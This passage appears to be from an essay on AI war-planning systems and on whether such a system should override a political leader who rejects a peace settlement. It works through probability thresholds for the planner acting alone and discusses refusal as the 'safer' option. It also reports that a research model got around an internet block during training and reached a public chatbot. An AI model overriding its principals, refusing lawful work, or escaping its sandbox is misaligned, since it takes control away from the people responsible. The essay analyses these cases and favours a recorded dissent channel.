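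Monitoring may catch such a message too late. On 20 September another OpenAI research model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An enemy could receive and publish an unauthorised offer in much less time.

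In the worked example, imposing the settlement saves the state 18 points if the chance of recovery is really 0.2 and loses it 12 if the chance is really 0.7. A planner that compared only those numbers would act alone once it was more than 40% sure that the war was a losing one. That threshold is too low because overriding the leader leaves commanders and foreign governments unsure who is in charge, even when the planner is right. If that damage is worth 10 points, the planner would need to be about 73% sure. It would be relying on its own estimate, based on figures that the leader's staff may have altered, and if the government had given the same model to several ministries, they would all repeat any error.

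Refusal is safer because it leaves the decision with people, but refusing to plan a lawful operation is the veto Hegseth objected to. Refusing only unlawful orders would avoid that objection, but an order to gamble on a losing war is rarely unlawful, so the planner would usually have to comply.

The law can strengthen recorded dissent, without letting the planner exceed its authority, by specifying in advance who receives it. Under American law, a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may make recommendations to Congress on his or her own initiative after informing the defence secretary. A planner could have a similar channel, sending its comparison to a named committee whenever the leader rejected a settlement that the planner rated well above fighting on. The leader would know about the channel before the war began, so using it would not be a betrayal. But it would bring back the record effect,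 and she would have a strong incentive to call the committee's copy a leak.
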